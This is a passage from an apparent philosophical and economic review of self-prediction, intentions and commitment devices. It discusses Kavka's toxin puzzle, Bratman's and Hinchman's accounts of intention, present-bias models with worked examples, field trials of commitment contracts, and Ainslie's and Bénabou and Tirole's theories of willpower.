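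Poor odds of following through do not cancel the reasons for acting. White describes a criminal, Green, who stands outside a police station and expects that if he goes in to confess, he will leave without saying anything. Suppose a confession is worth 100, a failed attempt is worth −5, and he has a one in ten chance of going through with it. Going in is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so he should try. The importance of confessing and the chance that he will do it are separate terms in this calculation.

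Hieronymi gives a different reason for thinking self-prediction is not itself at fault. A witness may agree to testify partly because she is sure she will tell the truth. Nobody accuses her of evasion, although she too is relying on a forecast of her own free choice. Hieronymi also distinguishes a plan's difficulty from the planner's unreliability. Writing the review might be the professor's easiest option if he could count on himself to do it. This seems the best answer to Marušić, because extra preparation helps with a difficult task, but someone who will abandon the preparation as well needs to know how likely he is to follow through.

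How a planner should respond to the odds of dropping her plan depends on her other options. Hieronymi thinks it is usually best to find a way to do the right thing anyway. A parent who believes she should let her child cry, but knows she will give in, can leave the child with her partner. If the professor has no such arrangement, he should decline, because just resolving harder would be irresponsible when other people are relying on him. Resolving against the prediction makes more sense for Oedipus. The oracle tells him he will kill his father, but his resolve never wavers, and the Fates have to deceive him to make the prediction come true.

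### What a predicted failure can justify

White does not think that every prediction of failure justifies the next best option. In his main example, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to give this one away eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will impress a popular crowd. The expected-value rule seems to support him, because if he is going to betray his friend anyway, it is better to gain something from it.

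According to White's anti-opportunism constraint, a person who expects not to take the best option may choose a second-best one only for reasons that do not conflict with the best option. The email is permissible because it spares the mother's feelings, as a kind telephone call would. Pierre may not reveal the secret to impress the crowd, because keeping it would require him to give up that chance. The constraint would let him reveal it now if he would otherwise do so later, when it would do his friend more harm.

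Hieronymi agrees with White about both versions of Pierre but explains the fault differently. White objects to Pierre treating his own disloyalty as an advantage, while Hieronymi's objection is that Pierre is acting now on the kind of reason he thinks would be a poor reason to betray his friend later.

White's rule can leave the woman worse off. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units she gets from staying at home come from a film she would enjoy, and 1 from avoiding a hangover. Ordinarily she should stay at home if her chance of keeping to one glass is below 0.4. White's rule excludes the film, because she would have to miss it to go to the party and have one glass. She may then stay at home only if her chance is below 0.1. If the chance is 0.2, she must go to a party worth 2 on average instead of spending an evening at home worth 4. This seems too strict when her weakness harms nobody else. The rule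 is more convincing for Pierre, who owes his friend loyalty whatever he expects himself to do.

In another of White's cases, the constraint seems too weak. Patty is trying to give up smoking. She keeps an almost full packet because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her $10. Saving money does not conflict with giving up, so the constraint allows her reasoning, but having cigarettes to hand makes a relapse more likely. White considers adding a rule that gives little or no weight to losses from failure when an action helps a person succeed. He is unsure whether it is necessary, because expected value may already give the right answer. If throwing the packet away raises her chance of success by only one percentage point, it is worth doing as long as giving up is worth more than $1,000 to her.

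### Why intentions resist reconsideration

So far the planner has had to work around a fixed forecast. But the forecast may change if adopting a plan gives her a reason to keep to it, or a habit of doing so.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning starts from the fact that people have limited time and memory. Someone who decides to take the train to Paris can stop comparing trains with planes. Her plan is still partial, and she can fill in details such as the departure time and hotel later. This works only if the decision is fairly stable, so she should not keep reopening it unless something unforeseen happens.

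Bratman discusses a party much like the one above. In the morning a person resolves to have only one glass. He knows that at the party he will think it better to drink more, and that he will regret it afterwards if he does. One way to keep the resolution is not to reconsider it.

The philosopher Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Temptation tends to affect her judgement as well as her desires, so if she has resolved to limit her drinking at a party and reopens the question there, she will probably conclude that another glass is fine. It can therefore be rational to have a habit of not reopening the question. She can remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it without asking again whether those reasons are good enough. Holton thinks that weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily.

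The habit cannot be to ignore everything that happens at the party, because she must still respond to real news. If a friend falls ill, she should be ready to change her plans. But a tempted person may also be quick to find reasons why tonight is different.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, gives decisions a more limited authority. On his view, deciding now gives a person a reason not to deliberate again later, which saves her the effort. In the simplest form of this view, she may rely on that reason only if she is justified in believing that she would reach the same conclusion afresh. This works well for a train booking but does not obviously help at the party, where she expects to reach a different conclusion. Ferrero criticises accounts that make a decision work by adding an incentive, such as a reputation for steadfastness. He says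 they describe useful techniques of self-control, but the incentive has nothing to do with the original merits of the choice. He includes McClennen's account in this criticism.

Bratman also asks what happens if the person does reconsider. Keeping to one glass would go against his present judgement, while drinking heavily would break the connection between his earlier plan and his present action. Neither looks like governing oneself over time, although willpower seems to be a clear example of it. Bratman answers that many people care about governing their own lives over time, and that this concern gives the resolution weight at the party. If the woman values such self-government at more than 3 units, one glass is worth more than 8 to her, and she can keep to it without acting against her judgement.

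Bratman accepts that other concerns will sometimes outweigh this one. His account explains how willpower can be reasonable in someone who already has the concern, but it gives no reason to someone who lacks it. A planner who has the concern should include it in her simulation. If she leaves it out, she may foresee herself drinking heavily when she would have stopped at one glass.

### The toxin puzzle

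Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, is a hard case for any account of intention. A billionaire with a reliable device for detecting intentions offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. She gets the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks. She may not rely on ignorance, obvious irrationality or an outside arrangement such as a side bet to form the intention.

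When she imagines noon, she finds no reason to drink. She will already have the money or have lost it, and drinking will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink, and this seems to prevent her from intending to drink.

A sophisticated chooser ends up with nothing. A naive one might form the intention without thinking about noon, collect the money and then refuse the toxin, but the rules exclude that kind of ignorance. A resolute chooser would drink the toxin and end up with the money and a brief illness, which is much better than nothing. Resolute choice therefore seems to work better here, as it does at the party.

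Bratman thinks the two cases differ in what the person will regret. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, by Hinchman, reports Bratman's no-regret condition, which says that to form an intention, a person must expect that she will not later regret carrying it out and that she will regret not carrying it out.

| | Regrets carrying out the intention? | Regrets not carrying it out? |
|---|---|---|
| One glass at the party | No | Yes |
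| Drinking the toxin | Yes | No |

The party-goer can therefore form her intention, but the woman facing the toxin cannot. She could intend to drink the toxin if the billionaire paid her for drinking it, because she would then be glad afterwards that she had.

This distinction is plausible because the good evening depends on how much the woman actually drinks, while the million dollars does not depend on whether anyone drinks the toxin. A defender of resolute choice will answer that the money goes only to someone who would drink it. That gives someone a reason to want to be such a person at midnight, but no reason to drink the toxin at noon. Van Hees and Roy think the puzzle is mainly a conflict between acting as one intended and getting the best payoff. They argue that decision theory needs an extension to represent this conflict, because in the usual models an intention has no effects apart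 from the action it leads to.

### Hinchman's objection

Hinchman agrees that future regret matters but denies that the person has to expect to feel it. He imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She still loves them, so she plans to spend a week showing them how much. She knows she will later regret that week, and that the regret will last. By Bratman's condition she should be unable to form this intention, just as with the toxin, but she plainly can.

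Ordinary life has milder examples than a cult. Hinchman describes people who saw their parents grow bitter and regret nearly everything they had done when young. These people may expect the same to happen to them, but this need not stop them from making plans.

He therefore replaces expected regret with projected regret. When someone forms an intention, she imagines looking back on it from a future that continues her present outlook, and asks whether she could understand why she had trusted her earlier decision. She must avoid regretting that trust, which is different from being disappointed by how things turned out. The regret must also be fair, so it cannot rest on facts she had no way of knowing. The woman about to join the cult passes this test, because someone who still loved her parents would not wonder why she had visited them. The woman with the toxin fails it, because she would wonder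 what she had been thinking.

Someone who plans by imagining her future self need not judge a plan by what she predicts that self will think. She needs an accurate forecast of how much she will drink, for example, but when deciding whether to visit her parents, she can reasonably ignore what a cult will make her think.

An unwise plan can still meet Hinchman's condition, however. He describes an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but plans to buy them one more time. The addict imagines a future in which he is glad that he spared himself the pain, so he can form the intention to buy and even resist the temptation to run away from his dealer's door. Hinchman accepts this result because he is explaining how intentions stay stable. But anyone who can choose which future to look back from can probably find one in which she would approve of what she already wants to do.

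### Whether simulation can replace intention

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges the role Bratman gives to intentions. According to the abstract, he claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and turns a person's attention from what to pursue to how to pursue it. The abstract instead defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions.

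The evidence comes from experiments in which people make a series of choices. Their first choice depends on what they may be able to choose later, how likely each possibility is and how much it will pay. If they work this out by simulation, they are considering means while they are still choosing an end. According to the abstract, planning is therefore itself a form of deliberation, so an intention can at best arise at the same time as planning.

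This is a good objection to any rule that ends must be settled before means. The woman cannot sensibly decide whether to go to the party until she has considered what she will do there. But Bratman also gives intentions a role after a decision, which simulation alone does not fill. If she runs the simulation again at the party, using the preferences she has by then, heavy drinking scores higher, 8 to 5. The afternoon's result does not affect the new calculation unless something carries it forward. Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later choices, also recalculates its best action at every step.

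Reinforcement learning has a device that could make a decision persist. The abstract mentions "options", which group many small movements into one larger action, such as getting a drink. An agent that has chosen an option usually follows it until a stopping condition is met. An option that continued through a change of preference would be much like an intention that the agent does not readily reconsider. A theory of planning as simulation can therefore include something like Bratman's intentions, but this does not show that such intentions are unnecessary.

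Van Hees and Roy argue that an ideal agent's intentions usually add nothing to its plan of action, but that they can break ties. Bratman discusses a harder case, Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks neither course outweighs the other, so simulating both would not settle the matter. Bratman thinks a concern for governing his own life can give him a reason to keep to whichever he chose first. Ferrero doubts that an arbitrary choice can bind anyone later, since a fresh choice would be no less rational. But if the young man chooses afresh every month, he may do little good to either his mother or the Free French.

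## When a commitment device helps, and when it backfires

Strotz advised people who expect to drop a plan to bind themselves to it if they can. To follow this advice, a planner has to judge how hard it will be to keep to the plan, as well as whether she will. If the woman who expects to stay in bed underestimates how hard it will be to get up and agrees to too small a penalty, she will stay in bed and have to pay it as well.

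### Actual and expected present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens today. Economists often model it with a simpler formula than the hyperbolic one, in which the agent counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. A lower β means a stronger bias, and an agent with a β of 1 has none. When she simulates her future behaviour, she uses β̂ (beta-hat), the β she expects to have when the time comes, but her actual behaviour depends on β.

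Suppose a woman can fill in an insurance claim on Friday. The paperwork costs her 10 that day, and the payment is worth 15 on Saturday. Her β is 0.6. On Monday, both the cost and the payment are in the future:

0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 3

She therefore wants to make the claim. On Friday, only the payment is in the future:

0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1

She leaves the form alone because she prefers that by a margin of 1. A penalty of 1 for leaving it, due on Friday, would be just enough to get the claim done. A penalty due on Saturday would have to be 1.67, because she would discount it too. Whether she agrees to such a penalty depends on β̂.

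| β̂ | How she expects to value the claim on Friday | Penalty she thinks she needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | None | She buys no device and makes no claim |
| 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.25 | She accepts a penalty of 0.5, makes no claim and pays |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1 | She accepts a penalty of 1 and makes the claim |

With a β̂ of 0.65, she thinks a penalty of 0.5 is twice what she needs. On Friday, making the claim is worth −1 to her and paying the penalty is worth −0.5, so she pays. She ends up worse off than a completely naive planner, who would have kept the 0.5.

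*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) proves a general version of this result. If people choose the smallest penalty they think will work, anyone who even slightly underestimates her bias will choose one that fails. A weak device also attracts people who wrongly expect it to work. The woman with a β̂ of 0.6 would refuse a penalty of 0.5 because she can see that it won't work, while the woman with a β̂ of 0.65 would accept it.

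A seller could help by setting a minimum penalty, but only if it is high enough. With a minimum of 1, the woman with a β̂ of 0.65 would still sign up, because she expects never to pay the penalty, and she would then make the claim. A minimum of 0.5 would only double her loss, because she would otherwise have chosen a penalty of 0.25.

### How devices have worked in practice

John also reviews earlier trials of commitment devices.

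| Device | Accepted the offer | Succeeded | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a chosen date or amount | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year | Savings stay locked |
| Savings lost after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% | The savings |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting a gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Bets on one's own weight loss | Not measured | 20% | $143 on average |
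| Data-entry contract with a self-chosen target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) ran the trial of locked accounts in the Philippines. The accounts increased savings by 81 per cent on average, although half of the clients deposited nothing after opening theirs. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) ran the smoking trial, also in the Philippines. Their offer raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. About 4 per cent of those who received the offer accepted it and passed the test, so most of them would probably not have quit without it. But two thirds of those who accepted failed the test and lost their savings, 277 pesos on average.

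The data-entry contract, which Supreet Kaur and colleagues described in a 2015 paper, succeeded far more often than the others. Workers chose their own targets cautiously but could not choose the penalty, which was large, so they could not make the mistake of the woman with a β̂ of 0.65.

Paying for a gym membership in advance can also serve as a commitment device, because each visit is then free. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that fewer than a quarter of Americans with annual contracts went often enough to make membership cheaper than paying for each visit. Members lost about $600 on average. They may have expected to go more often, or they may have been willing to pay extra for the encouragement. But a flat fee encourages members only weakly, because they pay the same whether they go or stay at home.

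John then ran a field experiment in which people set their own penalties. The 913 participants had drawn up plans to save for expenses such as school fees by making regular deposits over three to six months. A bank in the southern Philippines offered a new account to about half of them, chosen at random. Each client chose a sum that would go to charity if she fell three deposits behind. The bank set a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the savings goal, and 80 per cent of clients chose the minimum.

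Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 accepted. Average savings at the bank were 429 pesos higher in the group that received the offer than in a control group, which saved 27 pesos on average. But 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost roughly a day's wage. More than half of these defaults came straight after the opening deposit, which meant that few of the defaulters had built up any savings.

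Some of the clients who stopped may have been unlucky. But most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan, whereas illness and lost income would have interrupted plans at every stage. The contract also waived the penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a natural disaster, and nobody used that clause.

To measure self-knowledge, John asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years. They said how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to open the account, but if they did open it, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The theory predicts this pattern if the usual penalty was too weak. The measure is rough, since the meals were imaginary and only 17 per cent of people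 counted as present-biased.

### How far people underestimate their bias

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) estimated both β and β̂ by comparing how much work college students wanted to do, predicted they would do, and actually did. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports these estimates as 0.85 for β and 1 for β̂. On average, the students had a mild bias and did not foresee it at all.

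Carrera and colleagues made similar estimates for 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members predicted how often they would go over the next four weeks, with and without being paid for each visit.

| Payment per visit | Predicted visits | Actual visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| $7 | 17.7 | 13.3 |

Carrera and colleagues used these figures, along with what members would pay for such rewards, to estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84. They list four other studies besides Augenblick and Rabin's that estimated both. β̂ was higher than β in all of them, although the gap was only 0.03 among payday-loan borrowers.

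A person with the gym members' averages will do something that takes 10 units of effort today only if the later benefit is worth more than 18.2 units, but she expects to do it if the benefit is worth more than 11.9. She needs help whenever the benefit is between 10 and 18.2, but she foresees this only when it is below 11.9. The range where she doesn't foresee it is more than three times as wide as the range where she does, so she will look for a commitment device in only a minority of the cases where she needs one.

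### The evidence on deadlines

For two decades, a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch was some of the best-known evidence on commitment devices. It reported that people did better on a set of tasks when someone else set a deadline for each task than when they set their own deadlines or had only a final one. This suggested that people know they need deadlines but set them badly.

That evidence is no longer reliable. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated one of the studies and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. In August 2026, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) presented evidence of fraud in the original data for that study. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies but said he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory.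 Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for a retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, the journal issued the retraction notice on 2 September.

Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students, but it is less clear that the deadlines help. John's review gives figures for an earlier version of this work, in which students could not submit anything late. With one task, 57 per cent of those who could set a deadline finished on time, compared with 46 per cent of a control group. With three tasks, 37 per cent of those who could set deadlines finished on time, compared with 47 per cent of the control group. A student who missed her own early deadline lost $15 to $20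 for work that she might have finished a few days later.

### Whether demand shows self-knowledge

Economists have often treated a person's willingness to restrict her own choices as evidence that she knows about her bias. Carrera and colleagues doubt this. They offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 49 per cent chose it. Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 only if they went no more than 11 times. About 30 per cent chose that, including nearly half of those who had chosen the contract for at least 12 visits.

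Nobody has a good reason to want both contracts. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth, and that others feel pressure to accept or like saying yes. Random mistakes can greatly inflate apparent demand for something few people want. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice one time in ten, 14 per cent will accept it.

To make members more aware of their bias, the experiment also showed some of them a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, but it also reduced the share who chose contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. If people accepted these contracts because they knew about their bias, one might expect greater awareness to raise demand.

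The members did have some self-knowledge, which showed in what they would pay for small rewards. On average, they expected to make 12.92 visits if they earned $1 per visit, so the reward should have been worth $12.92 to them as income, but they valued it at $18.30. Some of the extra $5.38 may reflect a general liking for rewards, but members also overvalued increases in a reward they already had, which suggests they wanted encouragement to visit. Members who valued this encouragement more were barely more likely to choose a commitment contract.

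According to John's theory, people who learn how biased they are should want a device less if it is too weak, so the fall in demand could reflect good judgement. Carrera and colleagues make a related prediction for people who face uncertain costs. But neither argument explains why someone would accept contracts for both more and fewer visits.

Another reply is that people will pay for commitment. In a trial by Frank Schilbach, 49 per cent of participants chose payments that depended on passing a blood-alcohol test when this cost them nothing, and 32 per cent still did when it cost them money. This makes politeness a less likely explanation for their choice. Carrera and colleagues answer that some people will still buy a contract at a higher price if they badly misjudge its value.

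Wertenbroch, writing about the retraction rather than the gym study, argues that researchers have found demand for commitment in many different settings. This is a good reason to believe the demand exists, but people could make the same mistakes in every setting. Carrera and colleagues allow that some of the members who chose only the contract for more visits may have really wanted to change their behaviour, but even in this group they found no link between that choice and the value members placed on encouragement. Carrera and colleagues' objection is a convincing warning against measuring self-knowledge by counting who signs up, though it doesn't show that every buyer is confused.

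Members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it made 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. Even so, Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting it left people $18.69 worse off on average. About 35 per cent missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off their visits and then crammed them in at the end, when some were not worth the trouble. The estimate depends on a model of members' preferences, and Carrera and colleagues say that the results may differ for other contracts or behaviours.

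They calculate that a reward of $1.90 per visit, offered to everyone, would raise average attendance by as much as the contract did and produce a larger net benefit. It would encourage every visit equally, so people would have no reason to rush at the end. Someone has to fund such a reward, but a planner could copy its structure by agreeing to forfeit a small amount for each missed visit. One bad week would then not cost her the whole stake.

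### What flexibility is worth

People sometimes abandon a plan because they learn something new, not because they lack self-control. *Choice Reversal without Temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) gives the example of a farmer who plans to sow a high-yield crop, then learns that the year will be unusually dry and switches to one that tolerates drought. If he had bound himself to his first plan, he would have had to sow the wrong crop.

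Casari and Dragone also tested this idea in an experiment. Participants had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise at one of three sessions, held two weeks apart. At the first session, they ranked the dates and could bid for the right to change their ranking two weeks later. Someone who was only impatient would want to put off the noise as long as possible, both when planning and when reconsidering, so temptation alone should not have changed anyone's ranking. Many people changed their plans anyway, and 44 of the 114 participants with data wanted to buy the right to change.

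The value of this flexibility depends on how often the planner will have a good reason to change her mind. Carrera and colleagues use a simple case to show how quickly uncertainty can make commitment unattractive. Suppose the effort of going to the gym on a given day is as bad as losing some amount between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely, and that the woman expects to have a β of 0.8. A binding contract would make her go however much effort it took.

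| | Visit worth $8 later | Visit worth $9 later |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to go if the effort costs less than | $6.40 | $7.20 |
| Days on which she would wrongly stay at home | 16% | 18% |
| Days on which she would rightly stay at home | 20% | 10% |
| Average gain per day from going on the first kind of day | 12.8 cents | 16.2 cents |
| Average loss per day from going on the second kind | 20 cents | 5 cents |
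| Should she accept a binding contract? | No | Yes |

In this case, she should accept only if she would stay at home wrongly at least as often as rightly. But whether she accepts also depends on her forecast of her own behaviour. If her real β is 0.55, she would wrongly stay at home on 36 per cent of days when a visit is worth $8. The contract would then gain her about 45 cents a day on average, but she refuses it because she overestimates her self-control.

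A penalty leaves the woman with the insurance claim more room for emergencies than a binding contract, since she can pay it and stay at home. But she may have to pay it when she is ill. On Monday she counts Friday and Saturday equally, so the claim is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to her. If there is a one in ten chance that she will be too ill to make the claim, and a penalty of 1 ensures that she makes it whenever she is well, she gets 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 on average, compared with nothing if there is no penalty.

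The more biased she is, the larger the penalty she needs to keep her to her plan, and the more she loses if illness stops her from following it. With a β of 0.2 she would need a penalty of 7, and she would do better without one if her chance of being ill were above 42 per cent. Someone with a severe bias may therefore be right to refuse a commitment device, even though she has the most trouble keeping to her plans.

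### Commitment after a false alarm

A planner can also underestimate her own self-control. Suppose the woman's β is really 0.7, so that on Friday the claim is worth 0.7 × 15 − 10 = 0.5 and she would make it without help. If her β̂ is 0.6, she expects not to make the claim, so she agrees to a penalty of 1 if she doesn't. The penalty costs her nothing if she stays well, but with a one in ten chance of illness it costs her 0.1 on average, for no benefit. If she instead paid a neighbour 2 to sit with her until she finished, she would waste 2 every time.

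She may never find this out, because she will probably credit the penalty or the neighbour for her success. She could learn more by going without the device when failure would do her little harm.

In *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, Benhabib and Bisin (2002) give a reason to expect such false alarms. They argue that standard models of present bias wrongly leave out people's ability to resist temptation. In their model, a person gives in only if the resulting loss is no greater than the effort of keeping her goal in mind. By Monday's standards, the woman loses 5 if she leaves the claim undone. She will make the claim if keeping her mind on it takes an effort equivalent to 3, but not if it takes 6.

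In Benhabib and Bisin's model, people give in to small temptations and resist large ones. Someone who often takes a second biscuit may therefore wrongly predict that she will also spend her rent money. The model also implies that people give in more easily when other problems occupy their attention, so a commitment device may be most useful for a plan that falls in a stressful week. Benhabib and Bisin present the model as preliminary and support it mainly with research on attention and the brain, not with records of people's plans.

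Someone who wrongly predicts that she will give in to temptation can still benefit from a commitment device if resisting takes effort. John cites a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which between 23 and 36 per cent of people could resist a temptation but found it costly to do so. Such a person might keep to her diet with chocolate in the house, but she would find it easier without the chocolate there. A fine for eating it would not help her in the same way, because she would still have to resist it.

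## How self-trust is built and lost between earlier and later selves

A woman on a diet can clear the chocolate out of her house, or leave it in the cupboard and rely on her later self to keep to the diet. Self-trust is this kind of reliance when it is justified, which means she has good reason to expect the later choice that her plan depends on. Much of that reason comes from her past choices. Her choice today therefore affects how far she can rely on herself tomorrow, and knowing this may change what she does today.

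### How one lapse leads to another

In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) describes recursive self-prediction, in which a person treats her present choice as evidence about similar choices later, and her forecast of those choices then affects the present one. One piece of chocolate makes no measurable difference to a dieter's weight, but eating it may make her doubt that she will keep to the diet. If she expects the diet to fail, she has little reason to refuse the next piece.

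Suppose that on each of six Saturdays a woman chooses between drinking heavily, which is worth 10 to her that night, and having one glass, which makes Sunday worth 18. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. The table shows how she values the options on the first Saturday night.

| | Heavy drinking | One glass |
|---|---|---|
| This Saturday | 10.00 | 9.00 |
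| The next five Saturdays together | 2.99 | 4.99 |
| All six | 12.99 | 13.99 |

For tonight alone, she prefers to drink heavily. If she had to choose once for all six weeks, she would prefer one glass, because hyperbolic discounting leaves distant rewards enough value to add up. An exponential discounter who halved values each day would also compare 10 with 9 tonight, but the ratio between them would stay the same however many weeks she added.

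In fact she can choose only for tonight. As she sees it now, the best plan is to drink heavily tonight and have one glass on each of the other five Saturdays, which would be worth 14.99. According to Ainslie, she holds back because she doubts she would carry out this plan. Moderation on the later Saturdays is worth 2 more to her than heavy drinking. If drinking heavily tonight would lower her chance of later moderation from 0.8 to 0.2, she would lose 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and gain only 1, so she has one glass. If she is at a wedding and thinks drinking heavily there would lower the chance only to 0.7, she would lose just 0.2, so she drinks heavily.

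Suppose she drinks on an ordinary Saturday and her forecast falls to 0.2. A week later, abstaining might raise it to 0.5 and drinking might lower it to 0.1. That difference of 0.4 is worth at most 0.8 to her, which is less than the 1 she gains by drinking, so she drinks again. Her tastes are the same as the week before, but she now loses less by drinking.

Ainslie compares the relationship between earlier and later selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people cooperate partly because the other player may retaliate. A later self cannot punish an earlier one for breaking a rule, but it loses confidence in the rule and so has less reason to follow it. When the reasons for and against following the rule are nearly equal, a small change in the person's forecast of their own behaviour can decide the choice, which then changes the forecast again.

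Ainslie thinks sudden cravings can arise in the same way. When something reminds a recovering alcoholic of drinking, she thinks she might give in. Her appetite rises in preparation, which makes giving in more likely. He expects this mostly in people whose resolve is weak or moderate, because someone who is sure she will abstain does not expect her appetite to lead to a drink.

A personal rule is one that a person makes for herself and nobody else enforces. To keep it, she must be able to tell a lapse from a permitted exception. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that this makes it easier to give up alcohol than to keep to a diet. The line between no drinks and one is clear, but everyone has to eat something. He cites research in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters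 lost weight in the long term. These figures fit his account but are weak evidence for it, because eating differs from smoking and drinking in many other ways.

### Why the idea is hard to test

Ainslie's theory depends on whether a person sees tonight's choice as a test of how she will act every Saturday or as an exception. Experimenters can change the rewards on offer, but her view of the choice may change from one minute to the next. Brain scans cannot show that view, and people can rarely report it.

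Ainslie relies partly on a thought experiment by Jon Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing a cigarette today then seems pointless. If the angel instead says she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has no reason to refuse it in either case, so Ainslie concludes that her present choice normally matters as a precedent.

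This conclusion goes too far. A cigarette can also make later smoking more likely by renewing the craving for nicotine, and the angel's promise rules out both this effect and any loss of confidence. The example shows that the smoker refuses for the sake of her later choices, but it does not show how her present choice affects them.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello came closer to a direct test in 2001. They found pairs of payments for which students preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both payments were further away. The students then faced the immediate choice again. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, report how many chose to wait this time.

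| What the experimenters told the students | Share who switched to waiting |
|---|---|
| They would face the same choice four more times and could decide afresh each time | 33% |
| The same, and today's choice was the best indication of the later ones | 46% |
| They had to make one choice for all five occasions | 84% |

If people use their present choice as a precedent, the second group should have been more patient than the first. It was, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some students in the first group may have thought about precedents without prompting, and others may have answered differently the second time. In a 2010 experiment by Hofmeyr and colleagues, a similar suggestion made smokers, but not non-smokers, more patient. Rats also become more patient when one choice determines their next three rewards, so grouping choices can increase patience without self-awareness.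 There is much less evidence that people group their own choices by treating one as a precedent.

### Finding out how strong one's will is

A person can learn from a lapse only if she does not know her own preferences perfectly. The economists Bénabou and Tirole build on Ainslie's work with a model of a person who does not know how strong her will is. The model covers two days, such as a weekend. The numbers below are illustrative and meet the model's conditions.

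Each morning a woman can take the day off, which is worth 8 to her at once, or start a difficult piece of work. If she starts, she decides in the afternoon whether to finish. Finishing takes 8 units of effort that afternoon and brings her 20 later. Giving up brings her 9 later. In the morning, she multiplies the value of everything after the morning by 0.8.

In the afternoon her will is either strong (β = 0.8) or weak (β = 0.7). She learns which only when she is hard at work, and by the next morning she remembers whether she finished but not how strong the temptation felt. Bénabou and Tirole defend this assumption about memory by citing research in which people remember pain and craving poorly and recall their own conduct in a flattering light.

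If only one day mattered, a strong-willed woman would finish, because 0.8 × 20 − 8 = 8 is more than the 7.2 she gets from giving up. A weak-willed woman would give up, because she values finishing at 6 and giving up at 6.3. This is what each would do on Sunday afternoon. On Sunday morning, a woman who thinks she has a strong will with probability p therefore values starting at

0.8 × [12p + 9(1 − p)]

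This is more than the 8 she gets from a day off only if p is above one third.

The weak-willed woman now has a second reason to finish on Saturday, because what she does will affect her confidence on Sunday. The table shows how she values her options on Saturday afternoon.

| | Saturday | Sunday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on Saturday, then start again on Sunday | 6.0 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Give up on Saturday, then take Sunday off | 6.3 | 5.6 | 11.9 |

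She knows she will give up on Sunday afternoon, but she values even half-finished work more than a day off. So she finishes on Saturday, which she would not have done if she had cared only about Saturday.

She can do this reliably if she began the weekend with a confidence of at least one third. Suppose she began with 0.2. If weak-willed people always finished on Saturday, finishing would leave her confidence at 0.2 and she would take Sunday off. In the model's equilibrium, a weak-willed woman with this little confidence finishes only half the time. Finishing is then better evidence of a strong will, and it raises her confidence to

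0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is just enough to make starting on Sunday as attractive as a day off, and she starts three times in seven. At that rate, finishing and giving up on Saturday are equally good for a weak-willed woman. If her confidence is below about 0.09, she doesn't start even on Saturday, so she never finds out whether she has a strong will.

Outside pressure can also stop her from learning about her will. If a parent makes the woman with a confidence of 0.2 finish on Saturday, she learns nothing and takes Sunday off. Left alone, she would have started work on Sunday about 26 per cent of the time. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that strict parents and rigid social norms can make people dependent on control. A commitment device could have the same drawback. But someone with too little confidence to start at all loses nothing by using one, and gets a day's work done.

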